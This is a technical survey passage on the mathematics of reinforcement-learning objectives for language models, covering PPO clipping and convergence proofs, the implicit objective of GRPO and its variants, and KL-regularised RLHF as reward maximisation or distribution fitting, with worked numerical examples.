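They caution that the theorem concerns the updates made as the policy and its data change, not PPO's surrogate for a single batch, which is an ordinary function with a gradient. PPO can therefore optimize a well-defined function on every batch even if the updates as a whole do not optimize any single function. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. The difficulty disappears without discounting, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the problem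 for language models that way.

### Proofs that PPO converges

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, build on the observation that the clipped surrogate has the same gradient, with the sign flipped, as a weighted hinge loss:

|A| · max( 0, ε − sign(A)·(r − 1) )

PPO's clipped objective turns each action in the batch into a two-class example. The label is the sign of the advantage, the score is r − 1, and the loss stops falling once the margin reaches ε. Each example is weighted by the size of its advantage, so getting the sign wrong does little harm when the advantage is close to zero.

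Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO with a separate probability for every action in every state reaches the best possible return. The proof assumes that the advantages are exact and that every action keeps appearing in the batches forever. The second assumption can fail in Hsu and colleagues' bandit, where the best action may stop appearing. Huang and colleagues also prove convergence for a modified algorithm with two-layer neural networks, where the clipping range affects only a constant in the convergence rate.

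Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set aside the connection with TRPO and treat PPO as gradient ascent on the return that reuses its data. The first step on each batch follows the true gradient, and the error of later steps is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since. For exact gradients, they show that after C batches of K steps each, the smallest squared gradient of the return so far is at most

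2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

where η is the learning rate, Δ₀ is the initial shortfall from the best return, and R and G are constants of the problem. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is the cost of reusing data. It is zero with one step per batch and grows quickly with more, and only a lower learning rate reduces it. The theorem promises a point where the return is nearly flat, which may not be the best policy. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a control method with a clipped surrogate, again by using first-order agreement.

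These theorems all describe where the sequence of policies goes, and none requires the policy that maximizes a single batch's surrogate to be a good one.

### Clipping in language-model training

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *BandPO* (2026) describes clipping as the dominant approach in training after pretraining. Developers usually give one reward to a whole response, and many estimate advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt, as in GRPO.

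*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the token-by-token surrogate as a first-order approximation to the objective "that we truly aim to optimize", which weights the reward by the ratio for the whole response. If δₜ is the amount by which token t's ratio exceeds 1, the approximation is

Πₜ (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ

Suppose an update makes each of the 1,000 tokens in a response 1% more likely. Every ratio is 1.01, far inside the clipping range, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely as before, while the approximation gives only 11 times. The same clip therefore allows much larger changes to long responses than to short ones. *EPIC* (2026) addresses this by using the ratio for all the text up to each token and deriving new limits from TRPO's framework. It reports better reasoning performance than with ordinary clipping.

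A fixed range also lets the probability of a rare token rise less than that of a common one. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient vanishes, but one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. *BandPO* makes the range depend on the token's probability. *TROLL* (2025) calls clipping "a crude approximation" of a limit on policy change, and instead projects the new policy back inside the limit.

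TRPO's bound still motivates much of this work, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026). The second paper states the bound with the largest KL divergence over all prompts, but limits the average over a batch instead because the maximum is impractical to compute. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the resulting method, as was also true of TRPO.

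Clipping can also introduce a surplus preference that has nothing to do with reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on random rewards, so every policy had the same expected return. The upper clipping limit still made the model's output less varied, and the lower limit made it more varied. Both limits also mattered when a larger model received true rewards.

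### Whether "objective" is the right word

In the PPO paper, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues call the clipped function their "main objective", and there is a good case for the name. The code differentiates this function, and the clip is meant to make increasing it safer. On the hopping robot's first update, the clipped surrogate reached its maximum at the updated policy. Engineers also want to get close to that maximum for one batch.

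Over a whole training run, though, engineers have no use for a high surrogate value. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a batch, so the surrogate equals the average advantage, which is zero if the code subtracts the mean from the advantages, as many implementations do. It then starts at zero both for a robot that falls over immediately and for one that runs across the room. Engineers can't tell from a plot of the surrogate whether the robot has learned anything, whereas falling cross-entropy does show that a classifier is predicting its labels better. They can't use the surrogate to compare two robots either, because it measures each one against its own previous policy.

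Researchers use the return both to evaluate PPO and to choose its settings. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues scored every run by its average total reward over the last 100 episodes, and they chose a clipping range of 0.2 because it did best on that score. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) observes that PPO permits any surrogate. Researchers who replace the clip still say they are pursuing the same goal, which suggests that the clipped function is not the goal.

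Cross-entropy is replaceable too, since Hui and Belkin trained accurate classifiers with squared loss, but minimizing it over the population gives the true probabilities, which people may want for their own sake. Maximizing a batch's clipped surrogate only gives a good policy for collecting the next batch. The word "objective" is accurate for a single update but not for a whole training run, which doesn't maximize any single function. A run of a million steps in batches of 2,048 uses 488 surrogates, each defined by the policy that the previous one produced.

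## GRPO and the function its gradient climbs

Developers often train language models on math and programming with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO's written objective can stay at exactly zero throughout training while the model learns to answer many more questions correctly. To find out what GRPO optimizes, we therefore have to work out which function its updates increase.

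### Scoring an answer against its group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without PPO's value network. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − p̂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂) )

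where rᵢ is its reward and p̂ is the share of right answers in the group. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the code typically skips the question.

### An objective that is always zero

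GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped formula, which multiplies each one by the ratio of new to old probabilities. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, consider the case where developers make only one update per batch. The current model then wrote all the answers, so every ratio is 1, as at the start of any PPO batch, and the formula reduces to the average advantage. For the group above, this average is (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58)/8, which is zero apart from rounding, and it is zero for every other group too. As a function of the current model, the formula is therefore zero everywhere, and so is its gradient.

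The training code nevertheless computes a useful gradient, because it treats the sampled answers, their advantages and the old probabilities as constants and differentiates only the new probabilities. With M answers yᵢ to a question x, the update is

(1/M) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

GRPO's updates make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Finding the function these updates climb requires averaging them over all the answers the model might have written.

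### How the weights determine the function

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, do this for a whole class of algorithms. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly, and replace Aᵢ in the update with any weight that depends only on whether the answer is right and how many of the others are. The average update is then the gradient of

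J = E_x[ h(p(x)) ]

for some function h that the weights determine. The gradient of h(p) is h′(p)∇p, so on any single question the algorithms all push in the same direction. They differ only in h′(p), the strength of the pull on that question.

REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Its average update is the sum of π∇log π over the right answers. Since π∇log π equals ∇π, the sum is ∇p. So h(p) = p, and REINFORCE climbs expected accuracy itself.

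In rejection sampling, developers discard the wrong answers and average the gradients of the right ones. This divides the REINFORCE update, ∇p, by the probability p of a right answer, which gives the gradient of log p. The result is exact if they keep sampling until they find a right answer, and approximate if they stop after M tries.

For GRPO, suppose the group is large enough that its mean and standard deviation are close to their true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). The average update is

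E[ (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The part containing −p drops out, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and ∇log π therefore averages to zero. The part containing r gives ∇p, as it does for REINFORCE. That leaves

∇p / √( p(1 − p) )

so h must have the derivative 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p), which is the same expression. GRPO therefore climbs 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived the same function independently.

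One can get all three functions by subtracting the group mean and then dividing by different quantities. Davis and Recht add a fourth possibility, dividing by the variance:

| Divisor | Function h | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as in REINFORCE) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean (as in rejection sampling) | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
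| Variance | log( p/(1 − p) ) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update is the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the answers are right. So despite GRPO's pull of 10 on very hard questions, its update at p = 0.01 is about a fifth of what it is at p = 0.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be about a twenty-fifth, so GRPO favors hard questions only by comparison with REINFORCE.

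Davis and Recht say they are not sure why the arcsine would be a good choice. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that statisticians use it to stabilize variance. An estimate of 2 arcsin √p from M answers has a variance of about 1/M, whatever p is. They leave open whether this makes training more stable.

### When questions compete

With only one question, all increasing functions of p lead to the same goal. With many questions and a limited model, doing better on one may mean doing worse on another, and the choice of h then determines which trades are worthwhile. Here are two such choices, with the average of each function over the two questions:

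| Success rates | Mean p | Mean 2 arcsin √p | Mean log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.02 | **0.31** | 1.03 | −2.21 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.30 | **1.15** | **−1.26** |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.75 | **2.36** | −0.35 |
| 0.98 and 0.56 | **0.77** | 2.27 | **−0.30** |

In the first choice, expected accuracy favors the first model, while GRPO's function and the logarithm favor the second. If the formal target is expected accuracy, this is a surplus preference. In the second choice, only GRPO's function favors perfecting a question the model already answers correctly 98% of the time over a larger improvement on one it gets right half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this extra weight on easy questions may contribute to the loss of diversity in models' answers.

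These figures assume large groups. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for small ones. With eight answers per question, GRPO's pull is about 1.9 at p = 0.5 and only 2.6 at p = 0.01, where 92% of groups contain no right answer and so produce no update. In the first choice, the function for groups of eight still gives a higher value to 0.4 and 0.2, but by less than a fifth of the arcsine's margin. In the second, it gives a higher value to 0.98 and 0.56, whereas the arcsine gives them a lower one. Developers who shrink the groups to save computing power therefore also change the function they optimize. Adding a sizable constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero changes it too, by moving h closer to p.

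### Success in k tries

People can often ask a model several times and keep an answer that works. The matching target is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, it is 7.5 at p = 0.01 and only 0.06 at p = 0.5, because a model that is right half the time almost always succeeds within eight tries. Success rates of 0.6 and 0.02 give an average pass@8 of 57%, while 0.4 and 0.2 give 91%. A developer whose users can check eight answers would gladly give up one percentage point of single-try accuracy for that gain. For that developer, the effect of GRPO's function on the first choice would be a benefit.

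The logarithm combines all these targets. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

so REINFORCE climbs only the first term. With M samples, averaging over the right answers gives the first M terms.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain how training on pass@k can lower single-try accuracy, or pass@1. On each question the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point the same way, but all questions share the model's parameters. Suppose that raising one parameter slightly increases the success probability p on a question at p = 0.01 and reduces it three times as much on a question at p = 0.5. Expected accuracy falls, so REINFORCE lowers the parameter. Pass@8 changes about 7.5 times as fast as p on the first question but only 0.06 times as fast on the second. Since 7.5 × 1 is greater than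 0.06 × 3, pass@8 rises overall, and training on it raises the parameter. Barakat and colleagues prove that when the two overall gradients conflict like this, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1. They illustrate the effect with language models on math and programming tasks.

Developers can also change the function without editing the loss, by changing how often they sample each question. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi 1.5, a language model, sampled each question in proportion to its failure rate. In GRPO, this sampling would multiply the pull by 1 − p, which leaves it near 10 at p = 0.01 but cuts it from 10 to 0.1 at p = 0.99. The function becomes arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)).

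### Dropping the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue against dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They also object that GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisors. *Reinforcement Learning* shows that the resulting advantages match, up to a constant factor, those of a method that compares each answer with the average of the others, so Dr. GRPO climbs expected accuracy.

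In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO while maintaining reasoning performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisors, length and the standard deviation, at the same time, so the result is better evidence about length than about the standard deviation. Two later papers tested the standard deviation separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by it generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), a model trained to express its uncertainty faithfully scored an average of 0.06 higher without the division.

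*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which moves in the other direction, toward log p, by dividing by the group mean. In maze tests with a small network, MaxRL with 16 samples per maze beat GRPO with 128. With four samples per maze, it beat a method that maximizes expected accuracy and used 128. On math problems with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or outperformed GRPO on all four benchmarks.

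Removing GRPO's divisor and replacing it with a stronger one both remove the extra pull on questions that the model has nearly solved. That pull may be harmful, which would explain why both changes helped. The best h may also vary, since the tasks and models differed a great deal. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, reaches that conclusion by analyzing a family of functions with pull p^(−γ), which includes expected accuracy at γ = 0 and the logarithm at γ = 1. The best γ depends on how developers measure success, how easily each question's success rate moves and how noisy the updates are.

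### Is the choice like hinge against logistic loss?

Davis and Recht play down the choice of h. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty maximizes every increasing h. They liken arguing about GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing about the hinge and logistic losses, which lead to the same classifiers when the classes are perfectly separable. They think the best choice depends on the task because all the algorithms are "chasing closely related objectives".

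The comparison holds in one respect. Long and Servedio found that, for classifiers, losses with the same optimum over all functions can favor different models within a limited family. The two-question examples show the same for h. Davis and Recht also acknowledge that h may affect how training proceeds.

Comparing GRPO to the hinge and logistic losses is misleading in another respect, because those losses stand in for an error rate that has no useful gradient. Expected accuracy does have a useful gradient, since the model samples its answers, and REINFORCE follows it directly. If expected accuracy is the formal target, choosing GRPO over REINFORCE means optimizing a surrogate instead of the target.

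A closer parallel is the choice between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. For an image classifier that samples its answer, maximizing p is the same as minimizing the mean absolute error, 1 − p, while maximizing log p minimizes cross-entropy. Both losses are minimized at p = 1 when the labels are certain, but Mao and colleagues found that cross-entropy gave a far more accurate classifier with 100 categories.

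*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar comparison on ImageNet, where a network was rewarded for sampling the right category. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with a large number of samples per image, although it follows the gradient of the target itself. MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training when it had enough samples. An untrained network picks the right one of 1,000 categories about 0.1% of the time, and at that success rate the gradient of the logarithm is 1,000 times as large as the one REINFORCE follows.

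According to Davis and Recht, algorithm designers usually justify their weights as a way to reduce noise rather than as a choice of h. *DeepSeekMath* reported its results as accuracy on math benchmarks, and no one identified the arcsine until other researchers worked backward from the update.

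## KL-regularised RLHF as reward maximisation or as distribution fitting

The functions that GRPO and its relatives maximize all depend only on the total probability of a right answer. A model that can write ten different proofs of a theorem therefore scores no higher than one that always writes the same proof. Developers who want to keep some variety often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. Training with this penalty can be described as maximizing reward minus the penalty, or as fitting the model to a particular probability distribution.

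### One objective, two descriptions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. Reward models make mistakes, but suppose for now that the rewards are right. For a given prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · D_KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model, π₀ the base model, y a whole response and r its reward. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the base model. In math and programming, developers use the same formula with an automatic checker supplying the reward.

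Now multiply each response's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. This gives the tilted distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

The model's KL divergence from it is

D_KL(π‖π\*) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ]

= D_KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[ r(y) ]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · D_KL(π‖π\*)

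Z does not depend on the model being trained, so raising J is the same as reducing the divergence from π\*, and π\* is the only model that maximises J.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is wrong and has a reward of 0, and the other two are right and have a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, each right answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling:

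| Model | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from base | J | KL from π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Always the second answer | 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Right answers only, in base proportions | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.12, 0.53, 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0 |

The last two columns rank the four models in the same order. Lowering β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the wrong answer becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, its probability in the tilted distribution is below 0.00005, and as β approaches zero, the distribution approaches (0, 0.6, 0.4).

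### The argument for fitting

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that KL-regularised RLHF is better described as fitting a distribution than as maximizing reward. Without the penalty, if one response has the highest reward, the model that maximizes expected reward gives that response a probability of 1, which they call distribution collapse. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this, because the collapsed model does maximize expected reward. They cite reports that models trained this way produce less fluent and more repetitive text in tasks from translation to code generation.

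Their next premise is that people don't want a collapsed model, even if its one response is the best possible. They admit that somebody who needs a document translated may want only the best translation, but they reply that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

The KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then e^r is that probability, and the tilted distribution is exactly the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. For example, if the base model gives two replies probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and they are 30% and 90% likely to be inoffensive, the second becomes one and a half times as likely as the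 first. With other rewards the Bayesian reading is looser, because developers decide how strong the evidence is when they choose β.

One could still call this ordinary reward maximization by moving the penalty into the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

But this reward changes whenever the model does. Korbak and colleagues object that the reinforcement-learning description gives no reason to choose such a reward, whereas the distribution-fitting description does, because the penalty turns the problem into matching a distribution.

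Their last step is a "double dissociation", in which reinforcement learning leads to collapse unless it also fits a distribution, while distribution fitting works well on its own. Their example of fitting alone is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the KL divergence with its arguments reversed and gets comparable results. They conclude that distribution fitting explains the success of RLHF. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) offers newer support. Sampling responses from the base model and training on them with cross-entropy, each weighted by e^(r/β), fits the model to the same π\* by minimizing D_KL(π\*‖π). In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 language models, this training did about as well as standard methods.

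The double dissociation shows only that the base model has to appear in the objective and that developers need not use a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Somebody who describes RLHF as maximizing reward minus a penalty can accept both points. Generative Distributional Control does without reinforcement learning, but it still needs a score or a constraint to define the distribution it fits. If developers removed the reward and kept only the divergence from the base model, training would just return the base model.

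Korbak (2024) says in a later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is "strictly more general". This is true, because D_KL(π\*‖π) averages over responses from π\* rather than from the model, so it is not an expected reward. But being more general does not necessarily make distribution matching the better description of RLHF.

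The fitting description is useful in practice because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A developer who wants a chatbot that never swears can define the target as the base model's distribution with all responses that contain swearing removed. The developer can then approximate the target by training, or by generating responses and discarding the unacceptable ones. If the result is bad, the developer can ask whether the problem lies in the target or in the approximation.

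### An identity that works both ways

No mathematical argument can establish which description is right. Given any distribution q that assigns every response some probability, fitting the model to q is equivalent to maximizing the reward β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) minus the KL penalty. The equivalence holds for each model separately, so it still applies when the family of models is too limited to contain π\*. Cross-entropy has surplus preferences relative to accuracy, but the penalized reward and the fit to π\* rank all models in the same order.

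Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the fitting description into an algorithm. It starts by solving the formula for π\* for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Reward models usually assume that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The term β log Z is the same for both responses and cancels. Developers can therefore put the language model itself in place of π\* and train it directly on pairs in which people preferred y₁:

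Loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) )

This is the logistic loss for two classes, with the difference between the two terms as the margin. At the start of training, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.5, doubling the preferred response's probability and halving the other's raises the margin to 0.69 and lowers the loss to 0.41. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. A perfectly fitted model would be the tilted distribution for the reward that best explains people's choices. This describes DPO as distribution fitting, but it can also be described in terms of reward, as in the paper's subtitle: "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

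### The filtered model

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Without a penalty, every model that is always right has the same, maximal expected reward. Dymetman singles out one of them, the filtered model, which is the base model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the three-answer example it is (0, 0.6, 0.4). Write π_f for the filtered model and A for the base model's probability of being right. For any model q that is always right,

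D_KL(q‖π₀) = D_KL(q‖π_f) + log(1/A)

The filtered model is therefore the closest to the base model of all models that are always right, and the tilted distribution converges to it as β approaches zero.

Minimizing D_KL(π‖π_f) directly would remove the need for β, but this divergence is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer any probability, and ordinary language models give every response some probability. A model that gives a wrong answer probability 0.001 and two correct answers 0.599 and 0.4 is almost identical to the filtered model, yet D_KL(π‖π_f) is infinite, while D_KL(π_f‖π) is about 0.001.

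Developers can make β very small instead, but Dymetman shows why this may not bring the model closer to the filtered one. In a toy problem there are five answers, of which the first three are right:

| | Probabilities | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Varied candidate | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% |
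| Concentrated candidate | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% |

Turning the varied candidate into the filtered model would require moving only 7% of its probability, compared with 54% for the concentrated candidate. But the concentrated candidate is right 5 percentage points more often. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.78 larger, so it has the higher J when 0.05 exceeds 0.78β, which means when β is below about 0.064.

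If the model could match any distribution, this ranking would hardly matter, because the tilted distribution would beat both candidates. To test a limited model, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and counted a sequence as correct if its first and last tokens matched. The model's choice of last token could depend only on the middle token. At β = 0.2, the best model found in training put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gave substantial probability to all nine correct sequences.

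Dymetman notes that the same limited family contains models much closer to the filtered one. But the closest, measured by D_KL(π_f‖π), is right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. A developer who mainly wants right answers would be better off with the collapsed model, so the objective did not clearly lead to a bad result. Still, the experiment shows that a small β does not guarantee a model close to the filtered one. Training also collapsed at small β when the model was flexible enough to match the filtered model exactly, although starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

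### Why trained models lose variety

Real language models show something similar. *The Choice of Divergence* describes how reinforcement learning on checkable problems often improves a model's single-try accuracy while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. Both this paper and *Beyond Mode Collapse* identify the standard order of the KL divergence as a cause. D_KL(π‖π\*) averages over the model's own responses, so the penalty for never writing some good response may be small.

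GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, disagree. A flexible enough model can match π\* whichever order developers use, so they examine π\* itself. For any two responses,

log( π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the optimal policy makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same as in the base model for any β, so a correct proof that was a thousand times rarer than another remains that much rarer.

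*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because π\* gives every output nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak if one output can be 10⁴³ times less probable than another.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the distribution by giving rare good responses a higher reward. In the three-answer example, raising the third answer's reward from 1 to 1.20 changes the tilted distribution to (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). They report that this method improved quality and diversity in language models and models that design molecules.

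With right-or-wrong rewards, however, π\* raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so a model that matched it would have a better chance of success than its base model in any number of tries. π\* therefore cannot explain why some models do worse than their base models over many tries. Such a model must either have failed to match π\* on its training questions or be doing worse on questions it did not train on.

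Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the way of fitting matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step. The target was always the filtered model, but they varied the measure of distance from it along a scale between the two orders of the KL divergence. Measures near D_KL(π_f‖π) produced the models most likely to find at least one proof in 256 tries, while measures near the usual order, D_KL(π‖π_f), produced those most likely to succeed in one try. Because the target was the same throughout, its shape cannot account for the difference.

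Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead blame expected return itself. They consider a model with one adjustable score per outcome, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, then following the exact gradient of expected return gives

d/dt log( pᵢ/pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

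Two right answers have the same advantage, so the one that is already more likely gains faster. If training starts again with the wrong answer at 50% and the right ones at 30% and 20%, with no KL penalty, the right answers reach about 82% and 17% by the time the wrong one has fallen to 1%. Keeping the base model's proportions would give them 59% and 40%.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected return and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. This understates the penalty's effect in this simple model, because J is highest at π\*, where the right answers have their original ratio. But if β is small, the model may first drift far toward one answer. This could explain why even Dymetman's flexible model collapsed unless training started from a moderate β.

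The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which the code treats as a constant. The average update is then Σ r(o) ∇log p(o). Cross-entropy training would make the same update, up to a constant factor, if the outcomes in the data appeared in proportion to their rewards. The method therefore fits the model to a distribution, although the paper presents it as a correction to reinforcement learning. In a test that asked for as many valid three-dimensional structures as possible, a language model found 90% of the valid answers with this method and 32% with GRPO. Both methods included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone was not enough for GRPO to find most of the valid answers.

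### When the code has a different gradient

Everything so far assumes that the training code follows the gradient of J. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over all possible responses, so the code estimates it from the tokens that the model happens to write. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine two popular estimates:

k₁ = log( π/π₀ )

k₃ = π₀/π − 1 − log( π₀/π )

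Both have the right average. But changing the model also changes which tokens it writes, and code that simply differentiates the estimate ignores this effect. The result depends on whether developers subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss:

| Estimate | Where developers put it | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Reward | The correct one | Stable |
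| k₁ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k₃ | Reward | Incorrect | Collapsed |
| k₃ | Loss | That of D_KL(π₀‖π) at each token | Stable |

Putting k₁ in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. Many GRPO implementations put k₃ in the loss, which reverses the direction of the KL divergence. In the three-answer example, if each answer is a single token and β is 0.5, the optimal policy becomes about (0.19, 0.49, 0.32) instead of (0.12, 0.53, 0.35).

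Shah and colleagues trained language models on math problems using either the correct gradient or k₃ in the loss. At β = 0.05, the correct gradient gave average relative improvements over k₃ in the loss of 6% on math and 19% on college science questions for a Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for a Llama model.

The error also affects which of the two descriptions applies. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with the reversed penalty is not, in general, the same as minimizing D_KL(q‖π) for any fixed distribution q. For single-token answers, code with this error still maximizes reward minus a penalty, but the simple identity with π\* no longer holds.

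### What developers do with the penalty

If the mathematics is neutral, the way developers choose β may show which description fits their aims. Somebody who wants a particular distribution should choose β to produce it. Dymetman suggests deciding what share μ of answers should be right and then calculating

β = 1 / ( log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) )

For the trained model to be right 90% of the time, β should be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Using the same β for both base models would set different target accuracies.

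Shah and colleagues instead trained models with several values of β and found that accuracy was generally higher when β was lower. They treated β as a setting that affects accuracy, like a learning rate. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance for choosing β.

Some developers also change the base model in the formula during training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes regular updates of this kind. Suppose a model matches π\* and then becomes the new base model. The next tilted distribution multiplies the original probabilities by e^(2r/β), as if β had been halved. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12 and then to 0.02. Developers who keep updating the base model are not trying to match any one of these distributions, though they may be using each as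 a safe intermediate step toward higher reward.

Early stopping, which Sinha and colleagues list among the usual remedies for collapse, is less informative for choosing between the two descriptions. J and the divergence from π\* improve together, so a developer who stops while J is still rising stops short of the optimum under both.

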